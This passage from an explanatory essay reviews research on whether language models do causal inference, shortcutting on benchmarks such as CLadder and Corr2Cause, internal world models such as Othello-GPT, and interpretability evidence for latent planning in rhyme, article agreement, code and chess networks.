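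A far simpler program also does well on these questions, so the steady improvement may not be progress towards causal inference. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many small decision trees, on surface features such as the length of the question, the sizes of a few of its numbers and whether it contains words like "increase". The random forest answered 87 percent of the questions correctly.

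CLadder's questions contain shortcuts. Suppose a question gives a recovery rate of 40 percent without a treatment and 60 percent with it, and asks whether giving the treatment would increase recovery. Comparing the two rates almost always gives the right answer in CLadder, although in general it is not enough, because healthier people may be more likely to get the treatment. For another type of question, the answer depends only on whether the wording is "affects" or "does not affect".

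Large models seem to use shortcuts as well. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the background conditions and the description of the causal graph, the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 points. When they deleted probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but was almost always wrong when the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working".

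Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that newer models saw CLadder questions during training and learned the patterns. They can't confirm this without the training data, but it is plausible. Four open models that had probably not seen the questions scored between 52 and 64 percent, and all four scored above 80 percent after training on 2,000 examples.

This explanation is probably incomplete. GPT-5.2 scored 15 points higher with reasoning, and it is not obvious why reasoning would help a model that only recognises patterns. Some of its largest gains were on questions about overall probabilities and correlations, which require several steps of arithmetic. The model may well be doing this arithmetic properly, but these questions belong to the level of association, so the gains on them are poor evidence that it understands interventions.

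The scores don't follow the order of Pearl's levels either. Without reasoning, GPT-4 got 98.5 percent on the average effect of an intervention but only about 63 percent on two types of question about association. But according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-4 did better on association (83 percent) than on intervention (68 percent) in the original CLadder study, which prompted it to work in steps. These results depend so much on question type and prompt that they can't establish whether models master the levels in order.

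### A second test with its own problems

Models that had learned general causal inference should also do well on a similar test they had not seen. Clarke and colleagues gave commercial models one such test, CounterBench, and all of them scored between 48 and 53 percent, where guessing gets 50. Even GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored only 52.

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 counterfactual questions about made-up things with names like "Ziklo". The model reads a description of a chain of causes and must say whether the last event would occur if the first had not. GPT-4o scored 53 percent when it answered directly, but 76 percent when prompted to write down the causal graph and reason in steps. A more elaborate procedure, which also made the model check its work and backtrack, brought several models to nearly 90 percent.

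A score near 50 percent can have more than one explanation. In four of the five categories, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question, which Clarke and colleagues may have encouraged by using a prompt that asked for one word. The wording of the questions is also ambiguous, since a statement that X causes Y leaves open whether something else could cause Y too. Their random forest, which had learned only CLadder's surface patterns, scored 79 percent on CounterBench without any understanding of causes, so the benchmark is not a clean measure of what the large models lack.

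### Working out causes from correlations

CLadder gives the model the causal graph. Jin and colleagues created a harder test, Corr2Cause, in which the model has to work out what the graph could be. Each question lists which variables correlate, states that there are no hidden variables, and makes a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it holds in every graph that fits the list.

For example, suppose A and B both correlate with C but not with each other. Then C must be a common effect, so "A directly causes C" is valid. Now suppose all three correlate, but A and C become independent once we know B. Three graphs fit:

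$$A\to B\to C\qquad A\leftarrow B\leftarrow C\qquad A\leftarrow B\to C$$

The claim "A directly causes B" is true in only one of them, so it is invalid.

Only about 15 percent of the test claims are valid, and a model could get 85 percent accuracy by rejecting everything. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of accepted claims that are valid, with recall $R$, the share of valid claims that the model accepts:

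$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29, compared with 20 for random guessing and 26 for accepting every claim, which gives a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 1. Compared with the second baseline, GPT-4 had barely any of the ability. The smallest of four GPT-3 models scored 0 because it accepted nothing, and the other three scored between 26 and 28 because they accepted most or all claims. Scale seems to have changed the models' default answer without improving their inference.

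Further training on over 200,000 examples raised the best score to 95, but that model's score fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the claims. GPT-2's score fell from 89 to 32 when they replaced the letters A, B and C with Z, Y and X, which does not change the problem.

Later models did much better when given a method to follow. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models built to reason at length before answering. The prompt described the PC algorithm, a standard method for this problem. It starts by linking every pair of variables, removes links between those that are independent, finds the common effects and then works out as many of the remaining directions as it can. With this prompt, o3-mini scored 66 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 65. When each stage had its own prompt, the scores rose to 84 and 80.

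In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) had already split the same algorithm into short questions. Their method improved the results of five earlier models. The improvement survived changes to the wording and the variable names, so it was not just another case of learning the test's wording. Models can therefore follow a procedure for causal inference when someone supplies it, but it is less clear that they would choose the right one themselves.

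### Tests closer to real problems

CLadder also can't test whether a model recognises that the evidence is too weak to support an answer, which is an important part of causal judgement. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, its questions contain all the information needed to answer them.

*CausalDS* (2026) tests more recent models as data-science agents that answer causal questions. GPT-6 had pass rates of 96 and 90 percent in two of the paper's rankings, compared with 81 and 69 percent for GPT-5.5. However, these agents can presumably leave the calculations to software, so a high pass rate may show only that an agent can choose and carry out a suitable analysis, not that its network represents the causes internally.

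Models appear weaker on open-ended questions. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked models 220 questions about how the world would differ if some condition changed, then converted each answer into a graph of events and mechanisms. The answers were fluent, but the graphs often had missing causal steps or disconnected parts, and some answers drifted from the condition in the question. A model that can calculate a counterfactual with a few variables may still fail to keep one coherent through a long explanation.

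### Do models only repeat causal statements?

In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues argued that language models are "causal parrots", which repeat causal knowledge from their training text. Such a model can give many correct answers. For example, a model that predicts text well will write that smoking causes cancer, because people often write it. On this view, the model has learned only an association between words, even though the words describe a cause, and it has no basis for answering a question about an intervention that nobody has written about.

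Next-token training is passive, but a model could still learn about interventions from it because people write about the ones they make. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) notes that scientific texts are full of interventions. For example, a paper may report that holding one variable fixed removed the correlation between two others. Such reports may explain how a model gets causal knowledge at the level of intervention. They don't refute the objection that models only repeat causal statements, since a model could repeat experimental results as easily as any other statement.

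Andrew Lampinen and colleagues offered a stronger reply, also in 2023. They trained agents to imitate records of an expert who first experimented on several variables to find out which affected which, and then used the results to reach a goal. The agents did not experiment during training. When they were later allowed to, they could discover and use causal links that had never appeared in the records, because they had learned a general strategy for finding causes. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a large language model could use such strategies in a text version of the task if its prompt included examples with explanations.

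This is good evidence against the claim that passive training can produce only parrots. It doesn't show that models learn the same strategies as reliably from ordinary web text as from records of an expert, or that a model can discover a new cause without running an experiment. The parrot description fits the fine-tuned Corr2Cause models of 2023 fairly well, because they failed when the letters naming the variables were changed. It fits less well when a model correctly follows a causal procedure with unfamiliar names and wording.

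### Internal models of a situation

The clearest evidence that next-token training can produce an internal model comes from Othello-GPT, a small GPT-style network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

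Li and colleagues trained probes that could read the contents of each square of the board from the network's activity with high accuracy. They then altered the activity so that it represented a disc of the other colour on one square. The network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, so the network was using the information the probes had found. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that much simpler probes worked if they labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white.

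In Pearl's terms, the researchers made the intervention, and the network's response shows that its representation of the board affects its output. The network did not answer a question about an intervention, but it did have a representation of the current position that changes with each move, which planning could use.

A network can predict well even if its internal model is inaccurate. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a transformer trained on taxi routes through New York. It nearly always predicted legal turns, but the street map implied by its predictions included streets that don't exist, and it often failed when the researchers forced it to take a detour. Its internal model would therefore be unreliable for planning new routes, despite its good predictions on familiar ones.

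Othello also differs greatly from ordinary text. The game has 64 squares and fixed rules, and the training data contained only Othello games. A network trained on the web has to represent many kinds of situation, most of which the text describes only in part. Ivanova and colleagues treat it as an open question how far language models have and use internal models of the world.

### Which of these abilities comes early

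Causal knowledge is the earliest of the three for which there is evidence. It improves gradually over much of next-token training and lags behind common grammar. But it is hard to tell when this improvement begins, because the EWoK benchmark mixes causal items with others and the only clear learning curve comes from a single training run.

Formal causal inference comes late. On Clarke and colleagues' CLadder questions, an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters scored 55 percent, and a related model with 32 billion scored 64 percent. About two thirds of that gain came from questions about "explaining away". For example, if the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. The smaller model got only 24 percent of these questions right, so it was mostly applying the wrong rule, while the larger one got 70 percent. The gain from scale seems to have come more from correcting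 this one mistake than from better inference in general.

Only models that reason at length, given a prompt that described the method, got strong results on Corr2Cause. Developers give such models reinforcement learning after next-token training, so their success can't be placed on the same timeline as grammar or EWoK. Next-token training alone might have produced the ability at a larger scale, but these results don't test that.

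Researchers don't know when language models begin to form internal models of a situation. Othello-GPT was trained on a single game, so its checkpoints would be weak evidence of when a model trained on web text learns to track a changing scene. The closest evidence is Zhou's study of how OLMo-2 learned to find facts stated earlier in a text, but that task doesn't require the model to work out how one event changes the situation.

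The 2020 conjecture could therefore be true for one meaning of causal modelling and false for another. Models may well acquire causal knowledge before planning, while formal inference could come after it. The internal model is the meaning that matters most to orthonormal's argument, and its place in the order is still unknown.

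## Planning inside the model: definition and experiments

In the discussion of his 2020 post, orthonormal defined planning as choosing a word now because most of the alternatives would leave you stuck later. Someone writing a limerick does this by ending the first line with "Peru", which has many rhymes, instead of "Lisbon", which has almost none. Orthonormal cited GPT-3's failure to rhyme as evidence that it did little planning of this kind.

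Gwern replied that the failure showed nothing about planning, because tokenization hides the sounds of words. The tokens for "light" and "night" don't show that the words rhyme, so the model has to infer this from how people use them. A person who had learned English only from such tokens could plan every line carefully and still fail to rhyme.

A model can also rhyme without planning. It can write most of a line without having selected an ending, then use the previous line to choose a last word that rhymes and fits. This will often work because common English sounds have so many rhymes. Samples of verse are therefore not enough to determine whether a model plans, and later researchers looked for planning in the network's internal activity instead.

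### Two conditions for latent planning

The definition that fits orthonormal's idea best comes from Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Latent planning is planning inside the network, without writing the plan down. (Plans that a model writes out before it answers raise different questions.) Suppose the input has $n$ tokens and the model will later write some word $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k$ is greater than 1, so at least one other token comes first. The model is planning for $t$ if it has an internal representation of $t$ that meets two conditions:

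- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write $t$ at that later position.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write words before $t$ that make $t$ fit.

For example, a model might have to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". If it already represents "accountant", and this makes it write "an accountant" instead of starting with "a", it meets both conditions.

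A model's output can be predictable several steps ahead without any planning. For example, if a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, an observer who sees it reach 4 can predict that it will write 10 three steps later. But the model can produce each number by adding two to the last one, so nothing about 10 has to influence the 6 or the 8.

"The capital of Texas is Austin" is harder to classify. After reading "Texas", the model may well represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. If so, the example meets the forward condition. It probably fails the backward condition, because any model would write "is" after "The capital of Texas", whether or not it knew the capital.

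Orthonormal's definition corresponds to backward planning, because he was interested in how a later word affects the present one. He also asked for a comparison between possible continuations, which Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions don't require. Someone who avoids a word because it would leave them stuck has compared several ways to continue, whereas a model can meet the two conditions with a single target.

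### Why finding a future word is not enough

Much of the earlier work looked only for information about later words. In *Future Lens* (2023), Koyena Pal and colleagues read upcoming tokens from a model's activity at a single position, though they did not call this planning. In 2025, Zhichen Dong and colleagues asked models to write stories and trained probes on the activity at the end of the prompt. The probes could predict features of the stories before the models wrote them, which Dong and colleagues took as evidence of planning.

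Hanna and Ameisen tested that inference. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the stories with the four most common animals and trained a probe to predict, from the model's activity at the last token of the prompt, which animal it would write. On Llama-3-8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used, the probe reached an F1 score between 0.6 and 0.7 in almost every layer. It scored similarly on some Qwen-3 models and worse on others.

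They then took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and copied the activity at the last token of the first prompt into the second, in every layer. If the model had stored its choice of animal there, the second story should have ended up with the first story's animal. This happened less than 10 percent of the time in every model, and in most cases the animal did not change.

So the probe had found information that the model mostly did not use. That information may have come from the prompt. A story that opens beside a pond is more likely to include a duck, and a probe can learn this association too. The words before the animal don't suggest that the model had prepared for it either. In one story, the model wrote that "a small, curious fox" darted into the garage, but many other animals could be small and curious. The test isn't conclusive, because the model could still read the rest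 of the original prompt, and its choice of animal may depend on information stored at several positions.

Future words are also hard to predict with probes on ordinary text. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on passages from a general collection to predict the token a given number of steps ahead. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight steps it was no better than guessing the most frequent tokens. If models do represent words far in advance, they seem to do so only when the text requires it, such as when a line must rhyme.

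### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The first strong causal evidence came from Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models, using a transcoder. This is a second network trained to reproduce the output of one part of the model using a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. The units are called features, and many respond to a single concept, such as rabbits. Researchers can trace which features strengthen which others, and they call the resulting diagram of steps a circuit.

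Researchers gave Claude Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. It wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

To test the forward condition, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point. The model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. They also injected features for "green", which doesn't rhyme and has little to do with carrots, and the model ended the line with "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word in 70 percent of cases.

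The evidence for the backward condition is that the planned word changed the construction of the sentence in the middle of the line. When the model was about to write "like", the "rabbit" features were strengthening other features that are active before comparisons, and "like a" leads naturally to an animal. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the comparison disappeared too, and the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit." Haiku also had two candidate endings available at once, which is a little closer to orthonormal's idea of weighing alternatives than the two conditions require.

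The 70 percent figure measures only whether the line ended in the right word, though, so it is evidence of forward planning. The printed lines vary a lot in how well they prepare for that word. "Upon the meadow's verdant green" builds up to it, while a line about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green" just adds it at the end. One of the lines with "rabbit" injected ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal more than the exact word.

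Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out two further limits. The evidence for planning in verse rests on a few persuasive examples, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment because the company has not released the model. These are good reasons to study open models, and several teams have now done so.

### Agreement with a word the model has not written

Hanna and Ameisen (Ameisen had also worked on the Haiku study) began with the shortest possible plan, in which one small word has to agree with the word after it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on three tasks:

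| Input | Next word | Planned word |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
| There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
| El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es (the sea animal with eight tentacles is) | el | pulpo (octopus) |

The first task had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". Every model did well on the rest, but a model can get those right by always choosing "a", which is much more common in English. The test is whether it chooses "an" when needed. The two smallest models never did, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes did, and only the 14-billion-parameter model did so more than 80 percent of the time.

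In the task with the dogs, models below 8 billion parameters mostly wrote "are" even when one dog was left, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". But when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, these models almost always gave the correct number. So the verb was wrong because the result of the subtraction had no effect on it, not because the models couldn't do the subtraction.

The larger models made a different mistake. When the 14-billion-parameter model was given "is" but three dogs remained, it often wrote that there was one dog, presumably because it was so sensitive to agreement that it changed the number to match the verb.

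#### Does "accountant" cause "an"?

A model could also choose the correct article from a cue in the description, without planning the noun, so Hanna and Ameisen examined the models' circuits. At the last word of the input, they looked for features that made the planned word more probable or that responded mainly to texts containing it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" strengthened other features that made "an" more probable.

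They then switched these planning features off in examples a model had got right, and multiplied them by five in examples it had got wrong. Switching them off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on examples that called for "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs its plan only to choose "an". Changing randomly chosen features occasionally hurt performance but never improved it.

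Multiplying the features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models already had much of the mechanism. Far fewer planning features were active when they failed than when they succeeded. Hanna and Ameisen call these circuits nascent. Simpler skills develop similarly, with the parts of a mechanism in place before the model performs well.

The planning features affect the output mostly through the intermediate features that choose an article. In one experiment, researchers changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed, so that only direct effects on the output remained. These were much weaker than the full effects. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, which would hardly count as working back from a goal, that the "accountant" feature directly makes every word that often appears near "accountant" more likely, including "an".

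Possibly, too, the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, so writing "an" would be starting the word, not preparing for it. This seems a fair worry about articles, but it is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog", where the model also succeeds.

The same method worked less well in other languages. In Spanish, no model chose the feminine "la" in more than 60 percent of the cases that required it, and few planning features were active. Chinese has measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread" and depend on the noun that follows. Replacing the features for one planned noun with those for another changed the measure word to the expected one in about 20 percent of cases in the smallest model and 52 percent in the largest. But the Chinese test used only ten sentences, and some of the features' influence on the measure word was direct, perhaps because certain measure words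 are close in meaning to their nouns.

These models had all received further training after next-token training, but orthonormal's conjecture is about next-token training. Hanna and Ameisen therefore also ran the first two tasks on versions that had received only next-token training. These versions were slightly better at choosing "an", so next-token training is enough to produce this kind of planning. In the task about dogs, only the models with further training reliably wrote "is".

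### Couplets in the same models

In the agreement tasks, the planned word comes only one word after the word it affects. To look for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics and had each model write the second line. The share of second lines that rhymed rose with model size, to about 60 percent at 14 billion parameters, or about 80 percent counting pairs that match only in their vowels, such as "craze" and "page".

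The larger models had learned something about sounds, even though tokenization makes sounds hard to learn, as Gwern had argued. For a rhyme like "stayed", they had separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and each feature responded to several spellings of its sound.

In one example of the circuit at work, the 14-billion-parameter model followed the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid." It showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Near the end, features that respond to the last few words of a line of verse became active. These directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought forward the features for the sound of "stayed" and made "laid" more likely.

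Interventions support this account. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features that signal a line is about to end, rhyming in the larger models fell below 20 percent. When they strengthened those features early in the line, the models rhymed too soon and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

A test of forward planning suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from a couplet with a different rhyme sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is a fairly strong effect given that these models don't always rhyme even without the intervention.

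The backward condition was harder to test, because a line can suit many endings. Suppose the first line ends in "stayed" and the intervention pushes the model towards rhymes for "night". If the model plans backwards, the second line it writes under the intervention should suit a word like "light" better than its original second line did. So Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both second lines and let the model complete each, still pushing it towards the new rhyme. The model produced a new rhyme about equally often from both.

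The intervention changed the middle of the line, and in the larger models the change was larger than random variation produces. But these changes didn't help the line reach its rhyme. This matters because some other studies treat altered intermediate words as a sign of planning.

There were a few signs of planning over two or three words. In some couplets, features for a word such as "night" were active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened features like this while the model continued plain children's stories. The model sometimes produced a fitting phrase, such as "a recurring dream" when they had strengthened "dream". But at most 10 percent of the outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to fit it. Hanna and Ameisen judged by hand whether the preceding words had been adapted.

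### Evidence for planning in small models

By contrast, Maar and colleagues concluded that all 23 of the open models they tested can plan. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

They replaced transcoders with a simpler technique. For each of ten rhyming sounds they had 105 first lines. To move a model from rhymes for "sick" to rhymes for "pain", they averaged its activity at the end of lines with each sound and took the difference:

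$$s=1.5\,\left(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}}-\bar{x}_{\text{sick}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activity in one layer, either at the last word of the line or at the line break. Steering means adding $s$ to the model's activity at that single position. The factor of 1.5 makes up for errors in estimating the averages.

When steered, nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one, except for a few of those weakest at rhyming. For example, without steering, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

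The test for backward planning used second lines that the models had written, with the last word and the whole first line removed so that nothing indicated a rhyme. One such line was originally "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model had built this line to end in an "-ick" sound, it should be more likely to supply one again, even without the first line. Every model produced a word with the original sound more often than chance.

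Maar and colleagues also used questions that suggest one noun from a pair as the answer, where one noun takes "a" and the other takes "an". Steering the model at the question mark changed the answer and affected the words leading up to it.

Something other than planning could produce the result of the regeneration test. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, stars or sleep. The second line will stay on that subject, and a line about stars is likely to end in "light" or "bright" even if the model never prepared a rhyme. Steering doesn't fully remove this problem, since an average over lines that end in "-ight" may reflect some of their subject matter as well as their sound. Averaging over many lines will weaken the effect of subject but may not eliminate it.

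### Where the model keeps the rhyme

In Haiku, the planned word was active at the line break. Ma and Rui asked whether the same is true of open models, and compared 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with the same method. They argue that the line break is a natural place to look if a model prepares a rhyme before starting the second line.

Probes at the line break detected information about the coming rhyme in all three model families, and more of it in larger models. In Gemma-3, a probe at the line break beat one at the first word of the second line by 11 percentage points in the smallest model and 38 in the largest. In the other two families, only the largest model showed a clear difference.

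They then tested whether the models used this information. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activity from one into the other at a single position. If that position carries the rhyme, the model should switch to a rhyme for the other word. This table gives the percentage of second lines that switched when they copied the activity in every layer:

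| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3, 4 billion | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75 | 2 |

Only the largest Gemma-3 model used the rhyme information present at the line break. The other models, including a Llama model more than twice its size, also had this information there, but it had almost no effect on their output. They continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

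In the large Gemma model, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break partway through the 62 layers. Copying activity at the last word could switch the rhyme in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Copying at the line break began to work at about the same depth and switched the rhyme 63 percent of the time at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Changing only what these heads carried between the two positions switched the rhyme 57 percent of the time, so they account for most of the effect.

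The models differed sharply, but the experiment used only five pairs of lines, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90 percent across pairs. A repeat of the experiment using steering, with ten rhyming sounds and far more data, gave the same pattern for the largest model in each family.

The results are less informative about planning itself. A high rate in the middle column shows only that the model rhymes with the word it was given, since copying the activity for "fear" over "fright" in every layer is almost the same as changing the word. A high rate at the line break is more informative, but the model might store the sound there and not use it until the end of the second line. The prompts that Ma and Rui list also fix the first three words of that line, and the researchers measured only its ending. So the large Gemma model meets the forward condition at the line break, but the researchers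 did not test the backward condition.

A model could also plan without using the line break. The last word of the first line already determines the rhyme, so the model could choose "rabbit" at that position and refer back to it throughout the next line. According to Ma and Rui, Maar and colleagues found that most open models up to 30 billion parameters keep rhyme information at the last word.

### Improvised verse and planned code

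Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set a stricter standard and applied it to verse and computer programs. To count as planning for a later word, a feature must favour that specific word. Suppressing the feature early must also change the next word and at least one of the words in between, and remove the later word from the output. They call it improvisation if a feature favours the word but affects only the step just before it.

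They tested Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, on the line about the carrot. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes as well as Haiku's lines did. But no group of features met the standard at any point in the line. Features favouring "habit" had an effect only at the last step, alongside some that respond to sounds and others that respond to phrases of compulsion like "had to grab". The model seems to have selected a word for both its sound and its link to compulsion, and to have done so only at that step.

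Code is a more natural place for a small model to plan, because one early symbol can commit the program to a whole approach. Nainani and colleagues used 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned version of the model solved correctly. One asks for the $n$-th tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with $n$ layers:

$$T(n)=\frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6}$$

For three layers, this gives 10. When the model was about to write the opening bracket of this formula, a feature favouring the later "2" was already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model instead wrote a program that calls itself on $n-1$ and adds 1, which gives the wrong answer. In another exercise, the model had to sort pairs by their second element. It wrote a comma after the list's name because it still had to specify the element to sort by. When the researchers suppressed the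 feature for that element, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

These look like real cases of an early symbol depending on a later one, but it's hard to say what the feature for "2" represents. It might represent the digit or the whole idea of using a formula. If it represents the formula, suppressing it would remove everything in the formula, including the digit. The model also planned in some exercises but improvised in similar ones, and even switched between the two on successive tokens of the same program.

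Nainani and colleagues also compared this model with its base version, which had received only next-token training. The base version solved the exercises that needed only improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning. It still planned, so they conclude that the later training refined an existing ability. They had selected exercises that the tuned model could solve, so the base model could not have scored higher. But that selection doesn't easily explain why the base model did worse only on the exercises that involved planning.

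### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues found planning in every model they tested with at least 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen found almost no backward planning in couplets at 14 billion parameters. Both teams tested Qwen3 models, so differences between models can't fully explain the different results. The teams also applied very different standards when testing the backward condition.

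Maar and colleagues hid the first line and tested whether the rest of the second line made the rhyme more likely than chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in view, pushed the model towards a new rhyme, and tested whether a line written for that rhyme did better than a line written for another. In the second experiment, the first line strongly favours the old sound and the intervention strongly favours the new one, so a small effect from the middle of the line could easily go unnoticed. Both results could be right if the middle of the line makes its ending slightly more likely, but not enough to matter much for whether the line rhymes. Some of that effect may come from subject matter.

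The results on "a" and "an" can be reconciled in a similar way. Hanna and Ameisen measured how often models chose the right article, and steering can make "an" more common in a small model that still chooses the wrong one most of the time.

The two teams also measured forward planning with different methods. Hanna and Ameisen identified rhyme features with a rule that they say finds only some of them, so their intervention left part of the original rhyme in place. The 40 percent success rate in the larger Qwen models is therefore probably an underestimate. Maar and colleagues averaged all of the activity at one position, which doesn't depend on finding the right features.

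Nainani and colleagues may also have missed some planning because their criteria require a feature for one specific word. A model that has planned a rhyme with "grab it" but not yet selected "rabbit" or "habit" would not meet these criteria, although it would pass the test that Maar and colleagues used for forward planning. The improvised couplet shows that Gemma-2-2B had not selected its last word in advance, but it is weaker evidence that the model had planned nothing at all.

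Differences in method don't explain all of the disagreement. Ma and Rui treated all 14 models the same way, and only one, a Gemma model, used the rhyme at the line break. Size alone can't explain this, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't do it. Gemma models also split the comma and the line break into separate tokens, while the other two families combine them, but the smaller Gemma models showed no sign of the transfer. Ma and Rui leave the cause open.

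Haiku is still the best example of a model that shapes a whole line to fit its last word. It differs from the open models in design, training and probably size, and Lindsey and colleagues also studied it with a more elaborate tool and fewer examples. Until someone runs the open-model tests on Haiku, or Lindsey and colleagues' tests on the open models, we can't tell how much of Haiku's apparent advantage comes from the model rather than from how it was studied. All the open models are also small compared with the leading commercial models of 2026, so we can't infer much about what the larger models can do from the lack of backward planning in the open models' couplets.

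Whether a model plans also depends on the task. Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters uses the planned word "accountant" to choose "an", but does not use a planned rhyme to choose the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan for one kind of case at a time, depending on how hard the case is, how common it is and how much planning for it reduces the loss. Models constantly have to choose between "a" and "an", but few documents contain couplets, and a model can usually find a rhyme at the last moment. Hanna and Ameisen also suspect that next-token training reduces the pressure to plan, because it always supplies the correct next word.

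If they are right, planning doesn't emerge at a single point. In their Qwen models, planning for "is" becomes reliable at 8 billion parameters and planning for "an" at 14 billion, while planning for a rhyme isn't reliable at any size they tested. The forward part also develops before the backward part, which is the one orthonormal cared about. All of these studies compared finished models, so they provide evidence about the order in which abilities appear as models get larger, but not about when planning appears during a training run.

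### Lookahead in a chess network

Networks can learn to look further ahead than this when the task requires it. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues reported evidence of this in the network behind Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Chess programs usually look ahead by using separate code to try out moves and replies. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without that code, when it proposes a move in a single pass. They found that it represented good moves later in the game, and that in some positions its choice of the current move depended on these representations.

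This is backward planning in much the same sense as in the example of "accountant" and "an". A player may give up a knight now only because doing so allows a capture two moves later, so the later move has to influence the choice of the earlier one. The network is also a transformer, so the general transformer design does not rule out this kind of lookahead.

But chess differs from text in ways that favour planning. The rules are fixed, the whole position is visible, and a move that ignores what comes next often loses the game. Leela's network also learned from games that the program played against itself, so it learned to prefer moves that search and final results had shown to be good. A language model in next-token training learns from text that people have written, and it can predict most words well without knowing how the sentence will end.

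## Why next-token training may delay planning

In 2020, orthonormal thought that next-token training would hold planning back. Training scores each word separately, so it does little to discourage a likely word that leads to a dead end.

Gwern replied that predicting people who plan requires modelling their plans. For example, a crime writer may mention an unlocked window in chapter one because a later chapter reveals that the murderer used it. A model that can predict where the story is going will assign the mention a higher probability, so its loss will be lower. Next-token training therefore rewards planning, though perhaps only weakly.

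Nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous forum writer, doubted that a transformer would learn to search internally, which means producing several possible continuations, judging them and keeping the best. Nostalgebraist's own thinking seemed to work this way, with one part of the mind producing sentences and another rejecting most of them. GPT can't reject a bad argument, because by the time the flaw is visible the words are already part of its input. In principle, the network could run the search before writing anything, and a good enough model would eventually have to. But even simple routines seem to need more than one of a transformer's limited number of layers. Storing compressed versions of many texts is easier and keeps lowering the loss, so models might improve for a long time without learning to search.

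Nostalgebraist admitted that this was speculative, and the Leela chess network is a partial counterexample.

### How later words train earlier positions

Orthonormal's argument needs a correction. Each prediction has its own loss, but the loss on later words also trains the computation at earlier positions.

Suppose a text has three positions and the network makes one prediction at each. Attention lets position 3 read the activity at positions 1 and 2. Imagine that each position had its own copy of the parameters, $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$. The total loss would be

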